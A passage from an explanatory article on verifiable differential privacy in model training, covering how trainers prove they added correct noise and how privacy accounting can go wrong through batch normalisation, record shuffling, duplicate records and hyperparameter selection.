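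The trainer runs the algorithm on many samples of data and measures how much each number in the result varies. Numbers that vary more get more noise. If σᵢ is the variance of the i-th number and β is the permitted leakage, the variance of its noise is

√σᵢ · (√σ₁ + √σ₂ + …) / 2β

For two numbers with variances of 4 and 1 and β = 0.5, the noise variances are 6 and 3. These could reveal something about the data, so the trainer publishes only their hash. It then proves that it calculated them correctly and used them to make the noise.

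The seed is again the difficult part. In the published algorithm, the trainer supplies it privately and could pick one that gives very little noise. Repetto and colleagues rely on randomness from a verifier who follows the rules, but a verifier who knew the whole seed could subtract the noise. A jointly made seed, as in the 2024 system, would solve this. Repetto and colleagues applied the method to clustering, support vector machines (a simple kind of classifier) and database statistics, but not to neural networks.

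### When the privacy calculation is wrong

A proof that the hospital followed DP-SGD doesn't show that the stated ε is right. Someone has to calculate ε from the noise, the batch size and the number of steps, and the calculation has to match what the software does. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't quite meet this condition. It shuffles the records and cuts them into batches, as many trainers do, but the usual calculation assumes that each batch is an independent random draw.

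Wang and colleagues found that the usual privacy calculation covers the noisy sum, but many programs then divide that sum by the number of records in the batch at the end of each step. If including one patient's chart raises the batch from 100 to 101 records, the noise in every weight shrinks by about 1%. In a model with 10 million weights, an attacker who knows the other charts can measure the spread of the noise to within about 0.02%, which is precise enough to detect that change.

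In one of their examples, an attacker who correctly identifies half of the cases where the chart was present should, by the usual calculation, raise a false alarm in over 40% of the cases where it was absent. The corrected figure is below 20%. They also tested four published implementations on small datasets and found more leakage than the usual guarantee allows. Three of the four used Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training. Dividing by a fixed public number avoids the problem.

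The proofs don't rule out duplicate records either, the problem that Luck and colleagues raised. If the training data contains ten copies of a patient's chart, her ε is 5.5 instead of 0.55.

These proofs also don't cover how the trainer chose its settings. Suppose the hospital trains 50 models with different learning rates and sells the most accurate one. All 50 runs used the patients' charts, and the choice between them depended on the results, but the certificate covers only the privacy lost in the winning run.
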